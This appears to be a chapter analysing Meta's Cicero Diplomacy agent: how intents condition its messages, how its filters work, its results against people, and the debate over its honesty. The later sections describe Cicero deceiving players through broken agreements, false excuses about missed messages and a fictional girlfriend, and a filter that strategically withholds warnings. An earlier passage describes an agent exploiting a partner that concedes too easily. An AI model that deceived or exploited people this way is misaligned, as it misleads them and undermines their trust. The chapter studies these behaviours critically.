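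A second network learned to put a code into words, and reward training changed only the choice of code. In negotiations with people, this agent scored 5.42 before reward training and 6.26 after, slightly more than the word-by-word agent in both cases. The codes also improved rollouts, because the agent could simulate 10 different proposals instead of 10 paraphrases of one. With rollouts but no reward training, it scored 7.45, about half a point more than the word-by-word agent.

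Zhao and colleagues built a larger set of plans. Each plan has ten slots, and each slot can take 20 values, which allows about ten trillion combinations. They compared an agent that used these plans with a word-by-word agent that received regular imitation updates. Both agents practised and were tested against the same kind of simulated partner.

| Agent | Average points | Agreement rate | Perplexity on human text | Different messages used |
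|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation | 3.75 | 59% | 5.23 | 109 |
| Word by word, after reward training | 7.61 | 86% | 8.23 | 5 |
| Learned plans, imitation | 2.65 | 41% | 5.35 | 58 |
| Learned plans, after reward training | 7.27 | 87% | 6.14 | 202 |

The word-by-word agent scored slightly higher, but it used only five different messages in the whole test. It had learned that the simulated partner would concede if the agent kept insisting on the hat and the balls. The agent with learned plans asked about preferences, varied its offers and held out for the items that mattered most. Its perplexity also rose, but the network that turns plans into words hadn't changed, so the rise came from the agent choosing different plans.

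Zhao and colleagues did not test either agent with people. The more varied agent might still have relied on a partner that concedes too easily, as He and colleagues' reward-trained agent did.

### Cicero's intents

In Diplomacy, the orders for a turn are a natural kind of plan for a message, because they are precise, the planner can calculate their value, and much of the conversation is about them. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore conditioned each of Cicero's messages on an *intent*, the set of moves planned for the speaker and the listener. Formally, a message's intent is the set of actions the two would most likely take, on this turn and the next few, if they said nothing more after it.

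The training data came from 125,261 games that people had played on webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 contained conversation, with 12,901,662 messages in total. The team took a 2.7-billion-parameter language model pretrained on internet text and trained it further to predict each message. Besides the intent, the model's input included the sender's conversations with all six other players, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating on a scale from 1 to 5. During play, the team always set the rating to 5 so that the model would imitate stronger players.

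Cicero writes different messages for different intents, even when the board is the same. In one position, it plays England. If the intent is to land an army in Belgium with French help, it asks France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" (a move from Edinburgh to Belgium). If the intent is to land the army in Norway and help France take Belgium, it offers France that support.

### Labelling the messages

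The recorded games show what people wrote and what they ordered, but not what they intended when they wrote a message. Using the final orders as labels for intent would be a mistake, because the sender may have lied or may have changed their mind after a later conversation. Suppose England promises to support a French army into Holland and then attacks it. A model trained on that label would learn to associate an intent to attack with a promise of support, and Cicero might later make such promises whenever it planned to attack.

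The team instead trained a second network, the intent model, to predict a player's orders from the board and the conversation. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it supplied the labels:

1. An early message-writing network gave each turn of each game a "lie score". This was the estimated probability that a player would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".
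2. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model on the rest, the "truthful" subset.
3. To label a message, they hid everything that came after it. When predicting the recipient's orders, they also hid the recipient's conversations with other players.
4. They added an artificial agreement to the end of the conversation, in which each player told the other, "I've entered those orders."
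5. They recorded the orders that the intent model then predicted as the message's intent.

In the example, the intent model labels England's promise with an order to support France, even though England attacked. The message-writing network still trains on the lie, but with the promised move as its label, so it learns to offer support when the intent contains support. Because Cicero's intents contain the orders it plans to give, its messages usually match the orders it gives.

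To check the labels, the team marked by hand the orders mentioned in 194 messages and counted how often the predicted orders included them. A basic intent model's predictions included them 77% of the time. Starting from a network that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, and adding the artificial agreement raised it to 93%. Using only the truthful subset then raised it to 97%, removing more than half of the remaining errors.

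The selection concerns orders, so it doesn't make the training data honest in a wider sense. A player may lie about what Turkey said, or claim a friendship that won't last, without breaking a promise about this turn's moves. A lie that rarely provokes a complaint would get a low score and stay in the subset, while an honest player who changed plans without warning an ally might get a high score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, and gives a strategic reason for aligning Cicero's messages with its plans.

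### Choosing what to propose

During a game, the planner supplies the intent, and Cicero's part of it is the single set of orders Cicero currently plans to give. Basing messages on these orders makes coordination easier, but it can reveal an attack to the victim. It also gives the message-writing network an unfamiliar task, because people rarely announce that they are about to attack a neighbour. The message filters had to deal with both problems.

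For the recipient's half, Cicero picks the orders with the highest value to itself from those the recipient might really give. It considers only orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely ones, both in the planner's forecast of the recipient's play and in a model of what people tend to propose in such conversations.

Suppose Cicero is playing Italy and wants Bulgaria. Both forecasts give Austria a 50% chance of holding its position, a 40% chance of supporting Italy's attack and a 3% chance of abandoning a centre to Italy. Cicero won't propose the last option, however much Italy would gain, because its probability is below the 5% threshold. Support helps Italy more than Austria holding does, so Cicero makes it Austria's half of the intent and might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

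The planner's forecast also gives more weight to moves that would benefit the recipient, so Cicero can suggest a good move that the other player may have missed. An imitation model supplies the intent for later turns, because the team judged that careful planning matters less when the future position is uncertain.

### How a reply changes the plan

Messages also affect Cicero's moves, because its anchor policy depends on the conversation as well as the board. A new message changes the anchor, which changes the forecast of the other player's orders, and Cicero then looks for its best response to the new forecast. It repeats this calculation whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

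Because conversations are private, Cicero makes a separate forecast for each opponent, using only the messages it has exchanged with that opponent. If Italy and Austria agree on a surprise attack, the forecast for France must not assume that France knows about it. Cicero then combines the forecasts, allowing for the likelihood that other players have coordinated in conversations it can't see.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the process with a game in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England and offers to call it off. They give the planner three possible replies:

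- **England agrees.** It writes, "Yes! I will move out of ENG if you head back to NAO." (ENG is the English Channel and NAO the North Atlantic.) Cicero puts the chance of an English retreat at 85%, withdraws its own fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
- **England refuses.** It writes that it can't trust Cicero not to betray it. Cicero now predicts an English attack with about 90% probability. It sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast.
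- **England tries to exploit the offer.** It promises to leave the Channel if Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they can defend, because leaving both places would make it too vulnerable.

An imitation model alone is much easier to manipulate. In an example from the supplement, the model gives England a 94% chance of landing an army in Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England never agreed, but the model now gives Belgium 85%. Players in the human records usually write such thanks after a real agreement, and the model has learned that the two go together without learning which causes which.

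The planner corrects this by checking what each move is worth. Suppose the anchor gives Belgium 85% and Norway the remaining 15%. At Cicero's basic anchor strength for its own moves, λ = 0.003, Belgium's advantage in the anchor is worth 0.003 × log(0.85/0.15), or about half a percentage point of the final score. If Norway is worth more than Belgium by a larger margin than that, Cicero still goes to Norway.

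Brown and colleagues measured the effect of conversation in Cicero's league games by comparing its final orders with those it would have given before anyone spoke. They counted the times when Cicero supported another player's move, or another player supported Cicero's, and the supported move took place. Conversation raised the count from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The people in those games averaged 3.5, so Cicero used talk to coordinate, but less than they did.

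### Did the intents improve the messages?

The team compared three message-writing models: one that saw only the conversation, one that also saw the game state, and the full model with intents. Two expert players judged an unfiltered message from each model in 126 situations. They marked whether each message was consistent with the game state, whether it was consistent with the plan, and whether it was notably better than an average person's.

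| Model | Consistent with state | Consistent with plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With game state and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement in consistency with the board came from showing the model the board. Intents mainly helped the messages match the plan, with 12 more of the 126 doing so. Ten more were high quality and four more were consistent with the board, but differences that small could be due to chance. The experts didn't know which model had written which message, but they had co-written the paper and had chosen the situations for being interesting.

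The intents didn't raise Cicero's score in simulated games. Against six imitation agents, Cicero averaged 32.0% with intents and filters, and 35.5% with neither. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitation agents respond to the number of messages more than to their content. In the human records, players who write to each other a lot are usually friendly, so the agents treat a talkative player as an ally. Cicero sends more messages without filters. Against six copies of the full Cicero, the version without intents or filters got almost exactly an equal share.

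*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) also found that message content made little difference to results in 180 games among copies of Cicero. Players who could exchange only messages about game actions ended with an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than players who sent random messages from old games, which is well within the margin of error. Games among computer agents are therefore a poor test of whether a message makes sense to a person. The expert ratings are better evidence that Cicero's messages do, but they don't show that using intents helped Cicero win more games.

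### Talk that isn't about moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues also show that much of the conversation is outside an intent's control. Their annotators marked the planned actions in 8,878 messages from people's games, and about half of the messages (4,412) contained none, such as "Lemme think about your idea." Cicero's labelling procedure attached orders to every message, but a list of orders gives little guidance on how to word a polite delay. Such messages depend mainly on what people wrote in similar conversations.

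Bakhtin and colleagues considered broader intents that would set a message's tone, focus it on particular moves or cover the actions of a third player. These would have been harder to label in the human data and harder for the planner to choose. They might also have given the language model combinations it hadn't seen in training.

Newer agents use language models to write broader plans. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) has general-purpose models play the full game and instructs them to record which moves they have agreed to, whether they plan to keep those agreements, and whether each other player is an enemy, an ally or something in between. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) prompts a model to list five bargaining strategies and choose one before it writes each message. Such plans can include trust and persuasion, but they rely on the language model's own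 judgement, whereas Cicero's planner could calculate the expected value of its proposed moves.

Other recent systems keep the plan narrow so that software can enforce it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for bargaining agents, fixes its simulated opponent's action and price before a language model writes the message, and tells the model not to change either. In *TradeWar* (2026), a simulation of trade talks, a program checks that a proposed agreement is valid and matches the current plan before the agent signs it.

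Cicero's intents gave it no comparable control over other uses of dialogue, which Bakhtin and colleagues say include asking questions, explaining its actions and choosing when to reveal information. If an ally asked why Cicero had moved a fleet, the answer came from a model of how people explain such moves, and it might not be the planner's reason. Cicero also couldn't plan for long-term trust, because it judged dialogue only by its effect on the current turn's orders.

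## Screening messages before they are sent

Intents reduced the errors in Cicero's messages but didn't eliminate them. Cicero sent around 130 messages per game, and a single absurd one could lose it an ally. A bad message also made later ones more likely, because the message-writing network tends to imitate its own earlier messages. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added a series of *message filters*, checks that reject a message before Cicero sends it.

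For example, when Cicero, playing Italy, asks Austria, "Could you support me into BUL in return?", the message has to make sense on the current board, fit Cicero's plan and reveal nothing that would harm Cicero.

### Nonsense

Nonsensical messages in Diplomacy are often fluent. In *AutoReply*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) collected examples from an earlier dialogue model. In one, Russia tells Italy that it should have taken Marseilles when it had the chance, although Italy already holds Marseilles. In another, Germany plans to take Belgium by moving a fleet to the Helgoland Bight, although that move doesn't help. A filter can catch such errors only by comparing the message with the board and the conversation.

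Cicero's nonsense filter consists of classifiers, networks that learn to tell good messages from bad ones. Human games supplied millions of good messages. The team made the bad ones in seven ways:

| Method | How the team made the false example | Error it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | Changed a country or place, so that "Move to Paris this turn" became "Move to Picardy this turn" | Wrong names |
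| Missing context | Kept the message but deleted one to three earlier messages from the conversation | Replies that don't follow |
| Filled gaps | Hid half the words and had a model fill them in without seeing the board or conversation | Plausible but wrong details |
| Weak writer | Had a model write the message from a short piece of the conversation, without the board | Messages that ignore the situation |
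| False reasons | Had the weak writer complete openings such as "I moved to the English Channel because" | Bad explanations |
| Numbers | Filled gaps with a model trained further on messages containing numbers | Counts that are off by one or two |
| Negations | Did the same with words such as "can't" and "won't" | Confusion about what is possible |

The team trained 16 classifiers on different sets of these examples. The classifiers also differed in how much of the board and conversation they received, and 12 of them received the intent as well. Each one estimates the probability p_k that a message is nonsense and has its own threshold t_k. The filter rejects the message if

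p_k > t_k for at least one of the 16 classifiers.

The request for support into Bulgaria therefore has to pass all 16 classifiers. Together they catch more errors than any one of them does, but their false alarms also add up.

To set the thresholds, the team used 1,448 messages from development games, 348 of which experts had marked as nonsense. At the chosen settings, the filter caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages, which means it also rejected about 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. Filtering reduced the share of nonsense from 24% to about 6%. On a separate set of 362 messages, 96 of them nonsense, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense. In Cicero's league games, it rejected 53% of the messages it checked.

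A filter this strict could make an agent's messages dull, because a precise plan for three units can go wrong in many more places than a reply like "Ok". Bakhtin and colleagues checked for this by measuring the messages that passed. Filtering lowered the median length by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. A simpler filter, which rejected any message containing a word to which the dialogue model gave a low probability, reduced length and mentions of specific places and units more. The classifiers therefore seem to have avoided the worst of the problem, though a long message full of place names can still be vague about what its sender will do.

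Some contradictions got through. In a test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked whether Italy could move an army from Apulia to Venice. Cicero later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy, played by a member of the team, replied, "You suggested I move to Venice!"

Shi and colleagues, several of whom worked on Cicero, tried screening messages with the dialogue model itself instead of a separate classifier. Their method uses the model to calculate how likely the recipient would be to answer a message with something like "I don't understand", and rejects the message if that probability is too high. A search program found 2,805 such replies for the method to use. On 588 test messages, the method caught 51% of the nonsense, and 29% of the messages it flagged were nonsense. A trained classifier caught 73%, but only 25% of the messages it flagged were nonsense.

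### Messages that contradict the plan

A message can make perfect sense and still contradict what Cicero is about to do. To detect this, the *intent filter* uses a model that predicts orders from the board and the conversation. If a is the set of orders Cicero plans to give this turn and m is the candidate message, the filter calculates

P(a | conversation with m added) − P(a | conversation so far)

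and rejects m if the result is below −0.005, a fall of half a percentage point.

Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to Italy's planned attack on Bulgaria. A message asking Austria for support raises that probability, so the filter allows it. The message "I think I'll leave Bulgaria alone" might lower the probability to 10%, and the filter would reject it.

The team tested the filter on 1,013 messages from five games between people and an early version of Cicero. Experts had found only 20 that contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) and rejected about 240 (24%) of the other messages, roughly 18 for every contradiction it caught. The 65% is uncertain because it is based on only 20 cases and the team had chosen the threshold using the same messages.

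The false alarms may have done little harm. A Diplomacy expert reviewed five games that Cicero played against itself and judged most of the rejected messages to be bad or "generic waffle" rather than clear contradictions. The expert found no case in which sending a blocked contradiction would have helped Cicero. In the league games, the filter rejected 19% of generated messages.

The calculation covers only Cicero's own orders for the current turn. A false statement about Turkey's plans, or a promise for next year that Cicero has no reason to keep, can pass if it doesn't change the prediction for those orders.

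### Messages that give the plan away

The intent filter does not stop Cicero from revealing too much. Cicero bases its messages on its real plan, so it may tell a victim about an attack in advance. In a Stanford lecture, Noam Brown, one of the project's leaders, gave an example from early testing. Playing England, the agent told France that it had hostile intentions and added, "You must be wiped from the board. Please provide a croissant." This message would tend to pass the intent filter because it matches the plan, but it also warns France to defend itself. Bakhtin and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who truthfully announces "rock" will lose.

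The *value filter* looks for such leaks. Cicero generates eight candidate messages and does the following for each:

1. It adds the message to the conversation and recalculates the anchor policy.
2. It reruns the planner from this anchor, which updates the forecast of how the players will move.
3. It keeps Cicero's planned orders fixed and calculates what they would be worth against the recipient's new forecast.

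In symbols, the value of message m is

V(m) = Σ π(b | m) × u(a, b),

where a is Cicero's planned set of orders, b is a possible set of orders for the recipient, π(b | m) is the forecast probability of b after the message, and u is Cicero's expected score.

Suppose England's attack is worth 0.20 if France leaves its coast open and 0.15 if France defends it. If England announces the attack, the planner estimates a 90% chance that France will defend, so the message is worth 0.155. If England asks a friendly question about Germany instead, the estimate is 20% and the message is worth 0.19. The value of the request about Bulgaria rises if the request makes Austrian support more likely.

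The forecast comes from the planner and not from the imitation model alone, so merely asking Austria to give up a centre for nothing can't give a message a high value.

Cicero used the filter only when the best and worst candidate messages differed by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it applied, Cicero dropped the three lowest-valued messages and chose at random among the other five. The team chose this method over always sending the highest-valued message because it wanted to prevent serious blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. This also limited how far Cicero could select its words for their effect on the other player.

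Dropping a fixed number of candidates can leave in some that reveal the attack. If five of the eight reveal it, at least two of them remain in the draw. If all eight reveal it equally clearly, their values hardly differ and the filter doesn't apply.

Experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the message the filter had accepted 62% of the time, which is better than chance (p < 0.05). This figure excludes pairs on which they had no preference, and the comparison doesn't show how much the filter improved Cicero's results.

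### Insults, repeats and invented lives

The remaining checks are simple rules. Bakhtin and colleagues couldn't use a standard detector of toxic language, because "Let's attack France" and "Why did you stab me?" are ordinary remarks in Diplomacy. They started from a public list of offensive words and added hostile phrases found in the human games. They also gave the dialogue model openings such as "He's such a..." after an aggressive message, and added the insults it produced to the list.

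Other rules dealt with habits the model had picked up from people. Players chat about their jobs, earlier games and problems with the website, and the model would invent such details. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game". The table shows how often each kind of rule rejected a message in a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages from situations in Cicero's first 15 league games.

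| Rule | Messages rejected |
|---|---|
| Exact repeat of a message already sent that turn | 3.8% |
| Fewer than 20 characters, if it opens the turn's conversation or follows another short message | 10.0% |
| Off-topic words | 0.8% |
| Offensive or rude language | 0.3% |
| Web addresses, common names, imitations of the website's automatic notices and other formatting problems | 1.1% |

The nonsense filter lets "ok" through, and the rule against short messages partly makes up for this. The team added that rule because one dull message tends to lead to another. Messages can easily get past any of these rules by accident. For example, a reworded repeat passes, and so does an insult or a mention of an invented dentist's appointment if it uses none of the listed words.

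### Which filters help the person on the other side?

The nonsense filter and most of the simple rules make Cicero's messages easier to understand, which helps both players. An ally can't give useful support if Cicero names the wrong region. The toxicity rules protect people from abuse, whether or not that affects the score.

The intent filter makes messages more consistent with Cicero's orders. This also helps the recipient, who has to decide whether to rely on the messages, but only for the current turn. Cicero can still change its plan after sending a message.

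The value filter favours Cicero because its formula includes Cicero's expected score but not the recipient's. It may still help both players when their interests coincide, for instance by removing a clumsy message that would have restarted a fight. But when Cicero plans an attack, the filter removes the information that would help the recipient most.

Together, the intent and value filters favour withholding information over lying. A false promise of peace may raise the expected value of an attack, but it also makes the planned attack look less likely, so the intent filter tends to reject it. An honest warning passes the intent filter but tends to fail the value filter. A message that neither announces nor denies the attack has the best chance of passing both. Brown described the aim similarly in the Stanford lecture, as sending either no message or one that is "much more bland", and not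 necessarily an outright lie.

People may not experience this as honesty. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that, in later games, players suspected a lie in Cicero's messages about twice as often as in messages from humans.

### Filtering the training data instead

Developers can also remove unwanted examples before training. The Cicero team did this on a small scale when it removed probable lies from the intent model's training data. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches for offensive language.

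Filtering the data takes computing time once, whereas an output filter has to run on every message. The difference matters in a live conversation. Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message on eight graphics processors, in a league with five-minute negotiation periods. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) points out that a developer who filters data offline can use a slower and more accurate classifier. Its example is a model with 1 billion parameters for live use and one with 27 billion for cleaning data.

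Rejecting messages also makes Cicero less talkative, which may hurt it against agents that treat talkative players as friends. Against six such imitation agents, Cicero averaged 35.8% without its nonsense filters and 32.0% with them, though the gap could be due to chance. Bakhtin and colleagues report no games against people with the filters switched off, so the filters' contribution to Cicero's results with people is unknown.

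Filtering the training data and screening messages during the game also catch different errors. Cicero produced most of its nonsense by using a normal sentence in the wrong situation, so deleting bad messages from the data would not have prevented it. Data filtering can't stop leaks either, because "I'm moving to Belgium" is useful to tell an ally but gives away the plan if sent to the player defending Belgium. Only a check made during the game can take the current plan into account.

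Filtering the training data addresses the cause of habits that come from it, such as insults. But Xu and colleagues warn that the filtering has to cover the pretraining text too, since a model can retain offensive language from it even if the later training data is clean. A model trained without any such language may also handle it badly and copy an insult from the other speaker. They instead keep the offensive prompts in the training data and replace the responses with safe ones, so that the model learns how to respond to offensive messages and needs no classifier once it is in use.

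An output filter does not change the model. If the model writes message m with probability p(m), and a share s of its messages pass the filter, then Cicero sends an acceptable m with probability p(m)/s. In the league, the nonsense filter rejected 53% of messages, so s was 0.47, and each message that could pass was about twice as common among sent messages as among generated ones. This includes messages with errors that none of the 16 classifiers can detect. If 2% of generated messages contain such an error, about 4% of sent messages will.

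An output filter is also easy to remove. Meta published Cicero's code and models, and anyone who runs the message-writing network alone gets unfiltered messages.

Changes made through the training data are built into the model, but they may not last. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) shows that removing documents with blocked terms can substantially reduce a language model's hazardous biological knowledge, while lowering its general knowledge scores by less than one percentage point. But *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators trained on filtered data produced more unsafe images after further training, even when all the new training images were safe. Neither experiment involved dialogue, but the second result suggests a risk for negotiating agents, which often go through several rounds of training after they have learned to write.

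## What Cicero's games with people showed

In August 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered the full Cicero system, including its planner, intents and filters, in an online league whose players didn't know it was a program. It scored far above average. Researchers still disagree about how much its messages contributed to that score and how honest the messages were.

### Forty anonymous games

Between 19 August and 13 October, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%. Its opponents averaged 12.4%, which follows from Cicero's score because the six opponents in each game share the remaining 74.2%. Cicero scored about 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3%. Diplodocus's average over 50 games with people had a standard error of 4 points, so Cicero's is probably uncertain by a similar amount, which still leaves it well above an equal share.

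Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league. The tournament is weaker evidence because players were ranked on their best three games, so those who played more could discard more bad results, and only six of the 21 participants played five or more games.

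The league allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, so that a game took no more than two hours. The league stopped play at the end of 1908, and a game that runs that long has 16 negotiation periods. Cicero sent about eight messages in each and had six opponents to talk to. Experienced negotiators might be better than a program at patient probing, but conversations this short leave little room for it, and people also have to work out their orders in the same five minutes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero's mistakes went unnoticed partly because of the time pressure and partly because people make similar ones. They expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder.

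Players couldn't see each other's usernames. The website had a general notice that it took part in AI research, but nobody told players when their game included an agent. Bakhtin and colleagues told them afterwards and asked for permission to publish their conversations. No message during the games showed that a player believed they were dealing with a program, although one player expressed suspicion about a Cicero account in a chat after a game.

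The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected players to treat a known agent differently. In their earlier games without talk, several people had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. The 25.8% therefore measures how well Cicero does with people who think it is human. An agent that everyone recognised might do much worse, because the other six players could combine against it.

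### Playing against people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues told their players in advance that they would face a program. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 per game, and ran 24 games with ten-minute turns. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. Before each negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked every message they sent as truthful, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as the truth or a suspected lie.

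Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if every place had been equally likely to win. Luck doesn't easily explain the difference. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria. Its strength evidently doesn't depend on secrecy. But no person had more than three other people to ally with, so the games don't show how a single known Cicero would do against six people.

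Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once players know that such agents exist. They measured detection with an F-score, which combines the share of programs a player identifies with the share of the player's accusations that are right. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. However, about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the F-score was calculated for detecting Cicero, a player who called every opponent a program would score about 0.8 without distinguishing programs from people. The score may therefore have risen partly because players became more willing to call an opponent a program.

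To measure persuasion and deception, the researchers trained software to extract planned moves from messages. They counted a message as successful persuasion if it suggested a move that the recipient had not been planning but included in their final orders. They counted a commitment as broken if a player said they would make a move and then didn't order it.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
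|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Cicero was about half as successful as human players at persuading people. Its messages may not fully explain the gap, because players who knew they were facing programs may have been less willing to follow a program's suggestion.

Cicero's lower rate of broken commitments per message is mostly due to how many messages it sent. Per player per game, Cicero sent about 205 messages and people sent about 107, while the software found 1.3 broken commitments by Cicero and 1.4 by people. Only about half of the commitments the software flagged as broken really were, and it missed 29% of the real cases. It also can't detect a broken alliance if the players never named a specific move.

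People nevertheless suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at spotting lies. People marked 45 of their own messages to each other as lies, and the recipients flagged 162 messages in all but caught only five of the 45. Their suspicions therefore show that people trusted Cicero less, but are only weak evidence that it lied more.

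People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, telling it 273 deliberate lies and each other 45. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Most of those messages went to Cicero, so dividing by the number sent to each kind of recipient is fairer and gives about 5.3% and 2.0%. The researchers suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

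### Moves or messages?

Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, credits Cicero's success to its moves. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he says Cicero has seen a lot of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make", but struggles to be convincing and doesn't react much to what others write.

Several results support him. In the games among copies of Cicero, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 supply centres, whereas talk made no clear difference. In the league, conversation only slightly increased how often Cicero and other players supported each other's moves. Diplodocus averaged 26% to 27% against six people without any messages, about the same as Cicero. The comparison is rough because the players and rules were different, but it suggests that good planning that accounts for human habits is enough to score about as well as Cicero.

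Talk is correlated with success in games among people. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in the messages from about 4,000 games. All eight were correlated with gaining supply centres in the same year, most strongly discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). This doesn't show that the talk caused the gains, because a player with good prospects also has more to discuss and more people who want to discuss it.

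Nobody has tested Cicero's planner without messages against people who are free to talk. A silent player in such a game would look unfriendly or absent, and might find no allies. Cicero may therefore have needed its messages to be an acceptable partner, even if its advantage over other players came from its moves.

### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, who worked on both Deal or No Deal and Cicero, wrote that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changes its mind. The essay *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes his full remark.

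Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve something other than telling the truth. Under this definition, a system can deceive without having beliefs or goals of its own. They give four main examples:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack.
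- In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a technical fault had stopped Cicero for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

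Meta did not contest the claim when the news agency AFP asked about it. The company called Cicero "purely a research project", trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the work in its products (Taipei Times, 2024). This leaves open whether the original description was accurate. The Cicero team had answered more directly in an online question session in 2022, writing as MetaAI_Official that the agent may change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie" to mislead opponents.

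Much of the disagreement comes from using the same word for stating a false plan, changing a plan after stating it truthfully, and keeping a plan secret.

Cicero's design discourages false statements about its plan, but doesn't rule them out. No part of the design selects a false plan to announce, but some messages contradict the real plan anyway, and the intent filter misses about a third of those. A promise to defend England if someone invades later may also get through, because it doesn't have to contradict any of the current turn's orders. The excuse about a girlfriend had nothing to do with orders, and came from a message-writing network that had learned from people who make excuses.

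Cicero's design lets it change its plan with little penalty, because the anchor policy only weakly influences its own orders (λ = 0.003). Suppose Cicero has agreed to leave England alone, and the anchor gives a 95% probability to orders that keep the agreement and 1% to an attack. The agreement then counts for 0.003 × log(0.95/0.01), or about 1.4 percentage points of the final score. If the attack is worth more than that, Cicero attacks. The calculation leaves out the trust Cicero will lose, and nothing requires Cicero to tell England about the change.

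The broken agreements with England and Russia could both be changes of plan. Park and colleagues' strongest example is the promise about the North Sea, which they argue can't be a change of plan because Cicero had already arranged the attack with Germany before making it. But Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it could have dropped the attack and then returned to it. Settling this would require the intents it calculated between those messages, which Park and colleagues don't report. Either way, England was left with a false belief that suited Cicero, which is enough to meet their definition of deception.

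Cicero withholds plans by design, because its value filter removes messages that would warn a victim. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that it would stop writing to a player it had decided to betray or annoy. He attributes this to the value filter rejecting every candidate message. The published version of that filter keeps five of eight candidates, so other filters probably contributed to the silence.

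Zijlstra also says that if Cicero's plans still involved working with the player, it would often open the next turn with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. People often accepted this as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating, with Cicero now in a better position, provided that it didn't use the excuse on them repeatedly. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned the line from the human games, where people often write it after a silence. The excuse was false, but no filter checked claims about which messages Cicero had seen.

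"Largely honest" thus fairly describes what Cicero wrote about its orders for the current turn, but not its conduct as a whole. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* also quotes the writer Gwern, who makes the general point that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property". A truthful message, a later change of plan and a well-timed silence can together mislead someone as effectively as a lie.

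Calling Cicero an "expert liar" goes too far in the other direction. Park and colleagues give examples of deception but do not report how often it occurred, and Cicero could not plan a lie over several turns. Adam Lerer, another member of Cicero's team, said the team had abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later. The restriction on lying was therefore at least partly meant to help Cicero win.

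Players can also deceive through their moves, so perfectly honest wording would not have prevented deception. In one game without talk, Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Zijlstra's home supply centres and then repeatedly ordered its units to support his. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus attacked.

### Language models at the same game

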